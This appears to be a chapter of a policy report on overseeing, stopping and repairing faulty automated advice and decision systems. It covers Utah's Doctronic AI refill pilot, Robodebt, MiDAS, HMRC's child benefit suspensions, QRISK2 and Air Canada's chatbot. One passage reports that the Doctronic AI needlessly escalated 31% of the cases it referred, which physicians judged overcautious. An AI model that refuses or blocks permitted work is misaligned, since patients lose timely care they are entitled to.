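Utah let Doctronic begin under close supervision, which it planned to relax in steps. Under a 2024 law, the state's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy can agree to suspend particular rules for a company that wants to test an AI product. According to the office's *Frequently Asked Questions*, it can do so only together with the agency that regulates the field. For Doctronic, that agency was the Division of Professional Licensing.

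A patient who wants a renewal proves her identity and photographs the label of her medicine. The software compares the label with Surescripts, a database of prescription records, and asks about side effects, other drugs and recent changes in her health. It then either recommends a renewal of 30, 60 or 90 days or passes the case to a physician. It can't start a new treatment, change a dose or renew a controlled drug.

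The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* sets out three phases. The three parties signed the agreement in October 2025, although it is titled a draft.

| Phase | Patients | What physicians review | Measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | The first 250 | Every renewal, before it goes to the pharmacy | Share of requests the AI approves, agreement with physicians, successful transmission |
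| Two | The next 1,000 | Every renewal, afterwards | The same, plus how often patients and pharmacists ask for a physician |
| Three | Everyone later | 5% to 10% of renewals each month | The same, plus patient satisfaction and speed |

In phase one, a physician makes the decision with advice from the AI. From phase two onwards, the AI makes the decision, and a physician can discover a mistake only after the pharmacy has the prescription.

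The agreement calls these measures benchmarks but sets no number for any of them. It does not require, for example, that physicians agree with 95% of the AI's recommendations before phase two begins, or that the pilot stop if agreement falls below 85%. The benchmarks therefore can't trigger either step. A high approval rate also isn't clearly good, since an AI that approved everything would score 100%.

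Doctronic must send the Office a monthly report with the numbers of approvals and denials, agreement rates, complaints and a random sample of cases. It must also report any harm it learns a renewal has caused, but the agreement sets no separate deadline for doing so, even for a death.

The state's power to end the pilot is much clearer. Granting the permission takes two state bodies, but the Office alone can terminate the agreement at any time and for any reason. Doctronic can do the same. If the company breaks its obligations, the Office can demand a plan to correct the breach, and the agreement becomes void if the Office finds the plan inadequate. The Office can also order additional safeguards while the pilot continues. It cannot switch the system off itself, but once the agreement ends, the company loses its protection and the Division can enforce the ordinary licensing laws against it.

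### The demand to suspend and the refusal

The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) learned of the pilot only after it was live. On 20 April 2026 the board sent a letter asking for the pilot to be "immediately suspended pending further discussion". Eleven of its 14 members signed. They argued that every refill requires a clinical judgement about the dose, side effects and new interactions, and that without one a patient can stay on an unsuitable drug for months or years. They also objected that the state had not consulted them. They did not cite a wrong renewal or an injured patient.

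The board's request could still be justified even though no error had been documented. A newly qualified doctor has to show her competence before she can prescribe, and the board could reasonably ask the same of a machine. The board asked only for a suspension, which the state could have lifted after a few meetings. Patients could meanwhile have gotten refills in their usual ways. Utah pharmacists, for instance, can dispense an emergency refill of many drugs without a prescriber's approval.

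The state replied the next day. In the Utah Division of Professional Licensing's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026), the heads of the Division and the Office pointed out that a licensed physician was approving every renewal before it reached a pharmacy. Phase one therefore did not carry the danger the board described, an AI renewing drugs with nobody watching. A suspension would have removed little risk and stopped the collection of evidence that both sides needed. The two heads added that medical professionals had examined the plan before launch, that the pilot would have to demonstrate consistent safety before phase two, and that the state could change or cancel the pilot. They also noted that the board had only an advisory role.

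On the evidence available in April, the state had the better argument against an immediate suspension. But its main reason applies only during phase one, and it depends on how carefully the physicians, who work for Doctronic, do their checks. The board would have had a stronger case if it had accepted phase one and demanded numerical limits, with an independent check of the results, before any move to phase two.

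The dispute also shows that medical knowledge and the authority to order a stop can lie with different people. The board's members had decades of medical experience but could not order a stop. The programme's five overseers were AI specialists, and none was a doctor, according to ABC News, although the state had sought medical advice from others.

### What Utah changed

The state kept the pilot running but narrowed it. Before launch, outside clinicians had persuaded it to take several riskier drugs off the list. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (May 2026) proposed also removing flecainide and similar drugs for irregular heartbeat, in response to concerns that members of the medical and pharmacy boards had raised publicly. Before each refill, patients on any of three drugs that prevent blood clots would be asked about bleeding, and any worrying answer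 would go to a physician. These patients would also need recent laboratory results and regular visits to a physician. The AI would no longer renew short courses of steroids on its own.

In the memorandum, the Office also conceded part of the board's case. Pharmacy records show which drugs a patient collected but not her kidney function or blood pressure, and the Office acknowledged that such gaps matter most in long-term illness, which the pilot treats. It still decided against requiring a full medical record for every renewal, because about 22% of adults in Utah have no primary-care provider and many of them would lose access. It preferred that Doctronic recommend that patients share their record or have a free video appointment, and note the reason when a patient declined both.

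The Office also proposed deleting a clause in Doctronic's terms of service under which the company "cannot be held liable for medical malpractice". The agreement preserved patients' right to sue, so the clause could have misled anyone harmed. It could also have weakened the company's financial incentive to stop a dangerous service on its own initiative.

Sources differ on how many drugs the state removed after the protest. The State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a set of slides for a later meeting with the board, lists one, while HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor’s Visit In One State* (2026) reports two. The slides also list new terms on liability and an independent evaluation of Doctronic's data.

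In May, the state published results from the pilot's first five months. According to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*, the AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the reviewing physician agreed with 91% of those recommendations. In the other 9%, the physician wanted more information, and a second physician reviewed the case. At least one of the two physicians approved in 97% of cases.

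The 97% figure overstates how often physicians agreed with the AI. The second physician apparently saw only the cases that the first had not approved, so a second opinion could only raise the rate of agreement. A fair test would also send some of the approved cases to a second physician, who might reject a few. The state's slides include a better comparison, that physicians agreed with the AI as often as with one another, but give no figures for it.

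The AI passed the remaining 28% of cases to a physician, who considered this appropriate in 69% of them and overcautious in 31%. In its data sheet, which TechTarget quotes, the Office called overcaution "appropriate and welcome" in a new system. Adam Oskowitz, a co-founder of Doctronic, told Fierce Healthcare that the company could "tune the system" to approve more. If it does, the published rates will apply only to the old version, and physicians should review the new one from the beginning.

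About three months after launch, nobody had reported a serious safety incident, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*. The company had rated the risk in every disagreement as minor-to-moderate or lower. This is encouraging but weak evidence about the AI alone, because physicians were checking each renewal. The sample was also so small that even if none of the 250 patients in phase one came to serious harm, the true rate of serious harm could still be as high as about 1.2%.

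The checks cover far fewer renewals in phase three. Suppose the AI issued 1,000 renewals a month, including 30 (3%) that neither physician would have approved. A monthly review of 5% to 10% of renewals would include between one and three of those 30.

In July ABC News reported that Doctronic expected to move to fully automated renewals soon. In October physicians still had to approve each renewal, according to the Hungarian news site Origo. The agreement's 12 months ended that month, and it is unclear whether the state granted the one extension the agreement allows. A fixed term is useful because the permission lapses without anyone having to prove an error, unless the company asks for more time and the state agrees.

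In June the American College of Physicians (2026) urged the licensing board to push for strong safeguards and physician oversight. By then the Office had set up a working group with the board.

Holland & Knight's *Utah Expands AI Sandbox Initiatives With New Healthcare Pilots* (2026) describes three more health pilots that Utah approved in October 2026. August AI will renew prescriptions much as Doctronic does, and Expect Fitness will plan pelvic-floor therapy. HealthDay reports that both need written approval from regulators before they reduce human oversight. The third company, Nolla Health, prescribes acne creams and met with the licensing board before the state approved it. A physician the board chose will oversee the reviews of its prescriptions.

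## Why documented errors often do not lead to a stop

An organisation can have the ability, the authority and even the duty to stop a faulty system and still keep it running, as New York did with MyCity for about 22 months after journalists documented its errors. Two studies have examined what eventually ends faulty systems. Most of the systems they cover make or support decisions about people rather than give advice, but the studies show how organisations respond when somebody points out an error.

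### Two studies of cancelled systems

Redden, Brand and colleagues (2022), in *Automating Public Services*, looked for automated systems that governments in Australia, Canada, Europe, New Zealand and the United States had paused or cancelled. In 2020 they asked experts for examples and searched news reports and government documents. They found 61 systems, studied 12 of them in depth and interviewed 23 people. Policing and justice accounted for 32 of the systems, welfare for 12 and health for only one.

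Governments stopped 31 of the systems after putting them into use, nine after a pilot and three during development. The other 18 cases were bans or moratoriums that came before any known use, many of them on facial recognition. The researchers counted the factors behind each decision and often found several for one system.

| Factor | Systems affected, out of 61 |
|---|---|
| The government doubted that the system worked | 31 |
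| Civil-society groups criticised it or protested | 26 |
| Journalists investigated it critically | 24 |
| Somebody took legal action | 19 |
| The government worried about privacy, fairness or bias | 13 |
| An official body reviewed it critically | 12 |

Evidence that a system doesn't work therefore matters, but outside pressure often accompanied it. Of the 31 systems already in use, 17 had drawn critical press coverage, and 18 ended because of an official review or a legal challenge. Of the 19 cases counted as legal action, nine were city councils passing bans. The other ten were legal challenges to a system, and eight succeeded. This doesn't show that lawsuits usually work, because a list of cancelled systems leaves out those that stayed in use after a lawsuit.

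*The Fall of an Algorithm* (Johnson, Andalibi and colleagues, 2024) partly avoids this problem by including algorithms that were still in use. It covers 40 campaigns against algorithms, drawn from research articles, three databases of AI incidents and conversations with experts. At least one organisation had abandoned the algorithm in 24 cases, and the other 16 algorithms were still in use. In a typical campaign, critics discovered a system or its harm, gathered evidence, publicised it and argued with the owner, who then decided whether to repair the system, abandon it or do nothing. Documenting an error is part of gathering evidence, so critics usually still have to publicise the error and argue with the owner.

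Owners chose to drop most of the abandoned algorithms. Courts and regulators took much longer, often several years. In Idaho, lawyers for people whose home care an algorithm had cut spent 2,000 hours and more than $40,000 on experts before they won a settlement. Press coverage could lead to a much faster decision. Two weeks after an Associated Press story about a tool that predicted child maltreatment, Oregon decided to drop it, although the pilot had been running for four years.

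Johnson and colleagues also found that owners gave up stand-alone products such as chatbots more easily than systems on which other work depended. NEDA took down its chatbot Tessa, one of the 40 cases, within a day of the screenshots. Advice systems that are stand-alone chatbots should therefore be relatively easy to stop, but MyCity was one of these and stayed online after its errors were documented.

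Both studies miss faults that operators quietly fixed and faults that nobody found. In an invented example of 100 faulty systems, operators quietly correct 60, nobody notices the fault in 20, and newspapers expose the other 20, of which 15 close. A study of closures would find press coverage in all 15 cases, even though operators corrected 60 systems without any. Johnson and colleagues also chose cases partly for how much public information there was about them, which may make publicity look more important than it is.

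Working out the real proportions requires a full list of systems, which governments rarely have. Britain's official register of algorithmic tools held 125 records in March 2026, 11 of which mentioned fraud, according to Computer Weekly's *UK government lacks ambition to fight tax fraud, says PAC* (2026).

### Robodebt

Robodebt was an Australian scheme that claimed money back from people who had received welfare benefits. It took a person's yearly income from tax records and spread it evenly over 26 fortnights, although the law based the benefit on what the person earned in each fortnight. Suppose a woman earned A$13,000 in six months of work, then lost her job and claimed benefits for the other six, correctly reporting no earnings. The average made it look as if she had earned A$500 every fortnight and hidden it, and she had to prove otherwise, perhaps with payslips that were several years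 old.

Officials knew of the legal problem before the scheme began. In late 2014, lawyers in the Department of Social Services advised that averaging might not be consistent with the law. The Department of Human Services, which ran the scheme, started using averaging in 2015 and expanded it in 2016. According to Schneider's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform*, a royal commission later concluded that people had known from the start that the scheme was inconsistent with social security law.

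In March 2017 a member of the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, which reviews government decisions, ruled that an average alone did not prove a debt. The ruling applied to only one person. An appeal could have produced a published decision, but the department didn't appeal, so others with the same kind of debt had no way of learning about the ruling. The Commonwealth Ombudsman investigated that year and recommended improvements, but had no power to order a stop. *Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* (2023) lists the tribunal, the Ombudsman, the lawyers involved and the Information Commissioner among the checks that "did not or could not" prevent the scheme from continuing.

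The ministers and the heads of the two departments could have ended the scheme at any time. Instead, the government changed its letters and procedures and dealt with disputed debts one by one. When Madeleine Masterton challenged her debt in court in 2019, the department recalculated it as zero, which left the court with little to decide. A second claimant, Deanna Amato, kept her case going. In November 2019, almost five years after the lawyers' first warning, the government stopped raising debts from averages alone, and days later it conceded that Amato's debt was not valid.

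In 2020 the government settled a class action and reduced to zero every debt that was based on averaging, according to a summary by the Australian financial regulator, APRA (2024). The Daily Aus' *Crude and cruel* (2023) reports that the unlawful debts came to more than A$1.7 billion. The outlet also reports that the head of the royal commission accused officials of "dishonesty and collusion" to hide the illegality. More evidence of errors would probably not have changed the minds of officials who already knew the debts were unlawful.

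### MiDAS

In October 2013 Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency replaced a 30-year-old mainframe with the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System, or MiDAS (Open Minds, *Audit Of Michigan Integrated Data Automated System*, 2017). MiDAS handled claims and also decided whether people who had received benefits had committed fraud. By August 2015 it had wrongly accused at least 20,000 people of fraud, according to Open Minds' *Michigan's Automated Unemployment Claims System Wrongly Accused At Least 20,000 Of Fraud* (2017).

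The agency could see signs of error in its own appeals. FOX 17's *State audit shows unemployment agency's computer failed* (2016) reports that the queue of cases waiting for a judge peaked at more than 26,000 in April 2015. In the fraud appeals they heard, judges upheld only 8% of the agency's findings. Open Minds calls this a 92% error rate, but it is a weak estimate for all cases because people with a good defence are more likely to appeal. However, the agency's own later review supports it, having found errors in 93% of the fraud cases that the computer had decided, according to the Associated Press (2017).

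The agency had the authority to stop the automatic findings at any time, but it kept them for nearly two years and let accused people appeal individually. In autumn 2015 it said that employees would start double-checking the findings, according to FOX 17's *New state audit highlights state unemployment agency's alleged shortcomings* (2016). Redden and colleagues attribute the change to pressure from the federal government and a federal lawsuit. The state auditor's report on MiDAS showed the public how bad the findings had been, but it came out in February 2016, too late to have caused the change. In 2017 the legislature passed a law requiring people to make the fraud assessments.

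Only the automatic fraud findings ended, so this was a restriction rather than a suspension or a withdrawal. At the end of 2023, the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency was still planning to replace the computer system, according to its *UIA says latest audit addresses pandemic-era issues* (2023).

Human involvement did not make the findings reliable either. The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017) reports that the agency was reviewing about 28,000 fraud cases from 2013 to 2015 and had reversed 47.5% of those it reviewed that year. Both staff and MiDAS seem to have taken part in most of these cases. If so, staff involvement made the findings much more accurate than the computer's alone, but nearly half were still wrong.

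### What carries over to advice

Robodebt and MiDAS made decisions, so every error produced a letter, a debt and usually a right of appeal, which gave people a reason to complain and lawyers a case to bring. Wrong advice usually brings no letter or right of appeal, so it will probably take longer to discover, and a court is less likely to stop it.

The way both agencies handled errors applies more directly to chatbots. Each agency could correct an individual case without changing the system that had produced it, and each correction left one fewer person who might have kept pressing for a wider fix. A chatbot's operator does the same if it fixes the answer that a journalist reported but leaves the outdated page behind that answer in place.

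### The child benefit suspensions of 2025

Britain's tax authority, HM Revenue and Customs (HMRC), had a similar problem but stopped much sooner. It pays child benefit, which people normally lose if they move abroad. To find claimants who had left, it checked them against Home Office records of air passengers. HMRC says its staff, not software, decided to suspend each payment, so the case is evidence about faulty data and organisation more than about automated decisions.

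In a 2024 pilot, experienced HMRC staff first checked payroll records and ruled out anyone who seemed to have a current job in Britain. HMRC then suspended child benefit payments to 3,656 people and found 61% of them ineligible, according to the National Audit Office's *HMRC's use of travel data to tackle fraud and error* (2026). The other 39% temporarily lost payments they were entitled to. HMRC regarded the pilot as a success because its other child benefit checks found only 50% ineligible. It measured how much fraud and error it caught, but had no target for limiting suspensions of entitled families.

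The experienced staff were not available in time for the full rollout in August 2025, so HMRC used temporary staff. The payroll check was too hard for them, so HMRC moved it to the end of the process. Operational staff made this decision at a workshop, without a formal risk assessment. The travel records also had gaps, so somebody who flew out of Belfast and came home by road through Dublin appeared never to have returned.

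HMRC suspended 23,794 payments in three months. The National Audit Office published weekly figures, which also include about 370 late enquiries without a suspension.

| Week beginning | New enquiries | Calls from claimants | Calls as a share of open enquiries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 September | 1,438 | 132 | 4% |
| 22 September | 2,520 | 403 | 8% |
| 29 September | 3,607 | 1,131 | 13% |
| 6 October | 4,024 | 1,486 | 12% |
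| 13 October | 4,599 | 2,156 | 13% |
| 20 October | 5,240 | 2,798 | 13% |
| 27 October | 743 | 3,205 | 16% |
| 3 November | 0 | 2,803 | 19% |

HMRC learned in mid-October that dropping the early payroll check had led it to open enquiries into the wrong people, a minister told Parliament (Tomlinson (2026), in *Child Benefit*). It still opened more enquiries in the week of 20 October than in any other week. At the end of the month it stopped opening new enquiries and began running the payroll check on open cases. Stopping new enquiries did not restart payments that HMRC had already suspended. It reinstated 5,327 of these by mid-November after running the check, while other families had to wait for staff to settle their cases. By July 2026 HMRC had closed the cases of 23,700 people and found about 14,400 of them eligible, according to a letter from its chief executive, Marks (2026).

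If HMRC had decided in advance to stop opening enquiries once calls in any week exceeded 10% of open enquiries, it would have stopped at the end of the week of 29 September and prevented about 14,200 suspensions. If the overall rate applied to this group, about 8,600 of those people were entitled to their money. The limit is easy to choose in hindsight, and HMRC had expected more calls as the work grew. The share had already come close to 10% in mid-August, on only 85 calls, but a stop then would not have been a false alarm, because the fault was there from the start.

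The payroll records were better evidence than the calls. HMRC's late check of them cleared 22% of all the cases. If an experienced officer had run that check on a random sample of 200 of the first enquiries, it would have cleared about 45. HMRC would then have known in August that it was stopping payments to people whose jobs appeared in its own records.

HMRC changed course within two to four weeks of the first signs of trouble, compared with years in Australia and Michigan. Families noticed at once that money was missing, journalists and MPs took up their cases, and HMRC ran the process itself. It also had a known remedy, the check it had used in the pilot. A single case can't show which of these factors mattered most, but all of them may be absent when a chatbot gives wrong advice.

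### Which delays a preset trigger would remove

A preset trigger works best against the habit of treating each error as isolated. In Michigan, each successful appeal settled only one person's case. If the agency had counted the results together, it could have acted after a few dozen hearings. It could have acted even earlier if staff had checked the computer's fraud findings themselves instead of waiting for judges. At an error rate of 93%, about 19 of every 20 findings they checked would have been wrong.

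Complaints that never reach the right person are harder to deal with, because a trigger that counts complaints misses them too. HMRC tracked complaints about child benefit as a whole, and these did not rise during the crisis, so a limit on their number would not have triggered a stop. Michigan's appeals also understated the problem. The state auditor found that the agency had not properly notified the people it accused in 2014, so they could not appeal in time. A trigger based on randomly chosen cases would avoid both failures, because it does not depend on anyone complaining.

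Someone must also be responsible for acting on documented errors. HMRC had no single senior official in charge of the travel-data work, and its internal auditors concluded that this had weakened its decisions. The same gap can prolong errors in written guidance. Britain's Department for Work and Pensions wrongly recorded 26,000 carers as having been overpaid, and its own flawed guidance led it to pursue some of them for debts. The problem persisted because of a lack of "integrated, concerted leadership", according to the Public Accounts Committee's *DWP warned over extensive new bank account check powers*. A trigger helps only if it names the person who must act and a deputy, because otherwise everyone assumes somebody else is handling the alert.

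A trigger for stopping a system does little about savings that an organisation has already counted on. HMRC had forecast savings of £366 million over five years, about £14 for every £1 spent. Michigan's fund for penalties and interest grew from $3.1 million to $102.5 million in four years, according to the Small Business Association of Michigan's *UIA to refund $20.8M*. Stopping such a system leaves a budget shortfall, and the official who has to explain it may set the trigger too high or find reasons to ignore it. Somebody who isn't responsible for the savings should therefore set the trigger before they are forecast.

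The pressure to save money can also return after a stop. In September 2026 Marks wrote that HMRC expected to save less than forecast and was working with the Home Office to limit the shortfall. One proposal was to look for absences over a longer period. In the first rollout, checking five years of records instead of one had increased the risk of flagging parents for absences before their child was born. HMRC promises a safeguard against that error, but it would be widening the search partly to make up the shortfall.

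When a trigger requires an operator to stop using a system, the operator may no longer have the staff or alternatives to replace it. Johnson and colleagues report that when US courts struck down algorithms that set people's home care, officials had to scramble to train human assessors. An operator in that position will be tempted to override the trigger, and its users may suffer if it stops the system.

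When an operator depends on a supplier, a trigger for stopping the system is not enough, because only the contract can make stopping affordable. Indiana bought a welfare system that wrongly denied thousands of people food stamps, health cover and other benefits. The company still expected the state to honour the contract, and the two fought a long and expensive court battle, according to Redden and colleagues. British MPs on the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee warned in *Rewiring the state* (2026) that the public sector depends on a small number of large technology companies.

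Robodebt was also hard to stop because some of the people who could have stopped it were hiding the reason to do so. They could have hidden an error count too, so a trigger in such a case needs someone outside the department, such as an auditor, who sees the figures directly and can publish them when they pass the limit.

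## Repairing past advice and returning to service

When HMRC stopped opening child benefit enquiries at the end of October 2025, it still had to restart the payments it had already suspended. Wrong advice also continues to affect people after the system that gave it is corrected, and those effects are harder to find. Suppose the example chatbot tells a woman with savings of 8,000 that the limit is 6,000, so she doesn't claim. The operator corrects the chatbot three weeks later, but she has no reason to ask again, so she goes without the money until she happens to learn that she qualifies.

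Johnson and colleagues found that when owners abandoned an algorithm already in use, in most cases they did not reconsider the decisions they had made with it. Those owners usually had records of the people affected. The operator of an advice system may not know who received the advice, so it will probably do less to correct it.

### What remains after a withdrawal

*The Algorithmic Imprint* (Ehsan, Singh and colleagues, 2022) defines an "algorithmic imprint" as the effects of an algorithm that continue after people stop using it. Its example is the 2020 A-levels, school-leaving exams that British boards offer in more than 160 countries. When the pandemic prevented the exams, the boards asked teachers to estimate each student's grade and rank the students without ties. An algorithm then adjusted the grades, partly to match each school's past results. After worldwide protests in August 2020,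 the boards withdrew the adjusted grades and used the teachers' estimates instead.

The researchers interviewed 33 students and 14 teachers in Bangladesh. Students there tend to do most of their studying in the last month or two before an exam, so their earlier schoolwork was a poor guide to their ability, and many schools had no thorough records of it. Teachers also customarily marked practice exams harshly, and many assumed the algorithm would raise the grades to compensate. When the boards withdrew the algorithm, they kept the estimates that teachers had produced for it. The interviews show how the algorithm could still affect final grades after it was withdrawn, but not how many grades were wrong.

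Wrong advice can also end up in other documents. An employer may have written a staff policy on tips after asking MyCity, and a benefits adviser may have copied the old savings limit into a leaflet. If the operator later loads that leaflet into the chatbot's documents, the chatbot could start repeating its own mistake. When the operator corrects the source, it should also search its other documents for the wrong statement.

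Ehsan told Georgia Tech that software does not necessarily come with an "undo button", and that developers should consider reparations for groups their algorithms harm. Much wrong advice can be corrected, but usually only if the operator can reach the people who received it.

### The steps of repair

To repair past advice, the operator works out which dates and questions the fault affected, finds the people who asked those questions, tells them what was wrong, and undoes the consequences where it can.

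Suppose the savings limit rose on 1 April and the operator corrected the chatbot on 22 April. The affected period starts on 1 April, when the old answer became wrong, even if the first complaint came two weeks later. At 800 savings questions a week, the chatbot had 2,400 exchanges about savings in that period, and the fault caused serious errors in 600 of them. Searching the records for the old limit, "6,000", would miss answers that applied it without stating it. Reading all 2,400 exchanges at five minutes each would take 200 hours.

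Writing to everyone who asked about savings is quicker than reading the exchanges first, but three quarters of them would receive a message they didn't need. This does little harm when the subject is a savings limit. A needless message about a possible heart condition could frighten people, so the operator has more reason to read those exchanges before writing.

The message should give the dates, the wrong answer, the right answer, and what the person needs to do and by when. For example, it could say, "In April our chatbot may have told you that the savings limit was 6,000. It is 10,000, and you can still claim for April." A vague message such as "We have improved our answers about savings" gives people no reason to act.

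A benefits office might undo some consequences of wrong advice by backdating a claim, accepting a late appeal or waiving a penalty, but it cannot undo them all. If a landlord turned away a tenant with a housing voucher on MyCity's advice, a correction sent to the landlord would come too late for that tenant, who may never have known why he was refused. A public notice or a message through tenants' groups would be more likely to reach him.

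The operator won't be able to contact every misadvised user, and some of those it contacts won't act. If 40% of the 600 misadvised users had left contact details and half of those acted on the message (both figures are invented), 120 people would recover their money and 480 would not.

### Anonymous users and deleted records

An operator cannot contact anonymous users to correct wrong advice. If it also deletes conversations quickly, it may be unable to tell which answers were wrong. New York deleted most MyCity chatbot conversations within 30 days, and The Markup published its test of the chatbot more than five months after the launch. If people had used the chatbot at a steady rate, the city could have looked up only about a fifth of their conversations by then.

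There are good reasons for both practices. A question about benefits can reveal a debt, an illness, a violent partner or an uncertain immigration status. Stored conversations can leak, and another department may want them for a fraud investigation. People who fear this may not ask at all, and they may be the ones who most need the advice. Keeping every conversation for years under the user's real name would expose all users to these risks to help the few who turn out to have received wrong advice.

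An operator can reduce this conflict by storing less. It needs an address, a topic and a date to send a correction, but not the conversation. It could delete the text after 30 days and, if the user agrees, keep those three items for a year. The topic alone can be sensitive, as with domestic violence, so the operator might choose not to record some topics, but then it could not warn the people who had asked about them.

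Users can also keep the record themselves. The Administrative Conference of the United States (ACUS) is an independent federal agency that recommends improvements to administrative procedure. Its Recommendation 2022-3, *Automated Legal Guidance at Federal Agencies* (2022), advises agencies to let users obtain a dated, time-stamped written record of their exchange. It also advises them to disclose how they store users' data and to keep a public, searchable archive that explains each update or correction.

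With the record and the archive, a woman could compare the answer she received in April with later corrections without telling the agency who she is. But she would have to think to check, and people rarely do when an answer seemed clear. The method would work better if charities and advisers checked for their clients.

### The heart-risk calculator in British general practice

QRISK2 estimates a patient's risk of a heart attack or stroke over the next ten years. Family doctors (GPs) use it to help decide whether to offer statins, which lower cholesterol. In April 2016 the software company TPP found a fault in the version built into SystmOne, its medical records system. According to Digital Health's *QRisk2 in TPP “fixed” but up to 270,000 patients affected* (2016), TPP said that the calculator, developed by another company, already lacked some clinical codes before it was added to SystmOne.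 Errors in translating codes between two coding systems then made the problem worse. Scores could therefore be too high or too low when the calculator took its data from the patient's record. The fault did not affect the score if a doctor cleared the form and typed in the details.

GP leaders said that pop-up messages had warned of possible inaccuracy for some months, but doctors could still use the calculator. Pulse's *Practices blocked from using CV risk tool on IT system following errors* reports that in May the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) directed TPP to disable it. The message on doctors' screens referred them to the online version of QRISK2, which did not have the fault. The regulator gave the same advice, according to The Pharmaceutical Journal's *MHRA investigates problems with cardiovascular risk calculator used in GP practices* (2016). Because a sound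 replacement already existed, the suspension caused doctors little disruption. On 9 June the MHRA (2016) confirmed that TPP had fixed the problem.

At the end of April, TPP gave GPs a list of patients scored since October 2015, but it later found that some of the problems dated from 2009. The final count of affected patients was 260,000 to 270,000, or about 100 in each of 2,600 practices.

Most of the errors were small, and the regulator called the overall risk low, but even a small error matters when it moves a patient across a treatment threshold. Doctors offer statins to people with a ten-year risk above 10% if changes in diet or exercise are not enough. A patient with a true risk of 11% but a score of 9% might never have heard about them. In a letter reproduced in Pulse's *In full*, the National Health Service therefore told practices to start with untreated patients whose risk had gone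 from below 20% to 20% or more. Patients who might be taking statins unnecessarily were third of four priority groups.

Doctors could not always work out what the correct score would have been. The repaired calculator used current data, so a patient's score might have risen simply because she was older. If she had been taking statins, they would have lowered her cholesterol, so a score below 10% did not prove that she had never needed them. The letter advised doctors to explain this uncertainty and let such patients choose between continuing statins and trying a period without them.

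Patients who had moved to practices with other software were harder to reach. The health service's data agency traced them and sent their new practices each patient's health service number, old score and new score. The letter described this as "the minimum necessary information" for finding them.

The review took much longer than the technical fix. NHS England's *Enhanced service specification* (2017) describes a TPP-funded scheme that began in February 2017, eight months after the calculator returned. Practices that joined could claim £6.50 for each affected patient. If practices had claimed for all 260,000, TPP would have paid about £1.7 million. A partner in each practice had to sign a declaration that it had contacted the patients who needed a review and started any necessary treatment by 31 October 2017. A practice that sent no declaration would have to return the money. Neither this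 document nor the regulator's notice estimates how many patients had a heart attack or stroke that a correct score might have prevented.

The health service could trace patients because it had a name, a stored score and a current doctor for nearly all of them. The operator of an anonymous health chatbot has none of these.

### DoNotPay's message to its subscribers

DoNotPay, which had advertised a "robot lawyer", knew who its customers were, but nobody had established which of its documents were wrong. The FTC (2025) alleged that the company had not tested whether its service performed as well as a human lawyer and had not hired or retained lawyers to check the quality of its legal features.

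The FTC's *Decision and Order* required DoNotPay to identify everyone who first subscribed between the start of 2021 and the end of 2023. The company had 180 days to email those whose addresses it held. A year after the order, it had to report, under penalty of perjury, how many customers it had identified.

On its page about the case, the FTC describes the email as a warning about the limitations of the service's legal features. The order prescribed narrower text, which informs customers that the FTC considers some of DoNotPay's advertising false and that the company has agreed not to claim, without enough evidence, that its service acts like a real lawyer. The email does not identify a faulty type of document or suggest that customers have old documents checked. Someone who had sent a defective legal demand in 2022 could read it and see no reason to do anything about the demand.

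This is partly because the FTC's complaint was about advertising. The agency could settle it without proving that any particular document was wrong, and DoNotPay neither admitted nor denied the claims. To repair the advice, somebody would first have had to pay lawyers to check a sample of past documents, and could then have told customers which types were unreliable. The FTC may use the company's $193,000 to compensate consumers, but a customer who received a payment still would not know whether she had a legal problem to fix.

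### Who bears the loss

When nobody repairs the consequences of wrong advice, the user bears the loss unless they can make someone else pay. Jake Moffatt made Air Canada pay. In November 2022, after a grandmother's death, Moffatt asked the airline's chatbot about reduced fares for bereaved passengers. It replied that a passenger who had already travelled could apply within 90 days of the ticket's issue. Moffatt bought two flights at full fare and applied within a week, but Air Canada refused because its policy did not allow applications after travel.

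In February 2023 an Air Canada employee admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words" and said the airline had noted the problem so that it could update the chatbot. So the airline was prepared to correct the answer for future passengers but not to refund Moffatt, who had relied on it. It offered a C$200 coupon, which Moffatt did not accept.

In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims decision, British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal found the airline liable for negligent misrepresentation. Liability required that Air Canada owed Moffatt a duty of care, which it did as a company dealing with its customer, and that it negligently made an untrue or misleading statement. Moffatt also had to have reasonably relied on the statement and lost money as a result.

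Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal replied that the chatbot was part of the airline's website. Air Canada also pointed out that the chatbot's answer linked to a page with the correct policy, but the tribunal saw no reason why a customer should know that one part of the website was more reliable than another, or have to check one against the other. It awarded Moffatt the C$650.88 difference between the fare paid and the reduced fare, plus interest and fees.

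The decision does not bind other courts, and the airline argued its case poorly, relying on contract terms it did not produce. A company with a clear disclaimer might therefore do better. Moffatt also had a screenshot of the answer. A user without one would depend on the company's records, which the company might already have deleted.

People who rely on official guidance are often in a weaker position. According to the Administrative Conference of the United States, US agencies generally hold that users cannot rely on automated legal guidance. If a tax agency's chatbot wrongly tells a woman that she owes no tax on a gift of property, she still owes the tax and may also owe a penalty.

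The main argument for this rule is that only the legislature can change the law. If a chatbot's mistake could create an entitlement, a software fault could commit public money that the legislature never approved. But the tribunal's reasoning about trust applies at least as well to a government website, whose readers have less reason to doubt it. An agency can also spread the cost of its mistakes across all taxpayers, while a claimant may lose a month's rent.

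Under Recommendation 2022-3, agencies should consider when good-faith reliance on automated guidance should be a defence against a penalty or other consequence of breaking a rule, and should announce their conclusion prominently. An agency that claims the right to depart from its tool's answers should also tell users so, including on the written record of the exchange.

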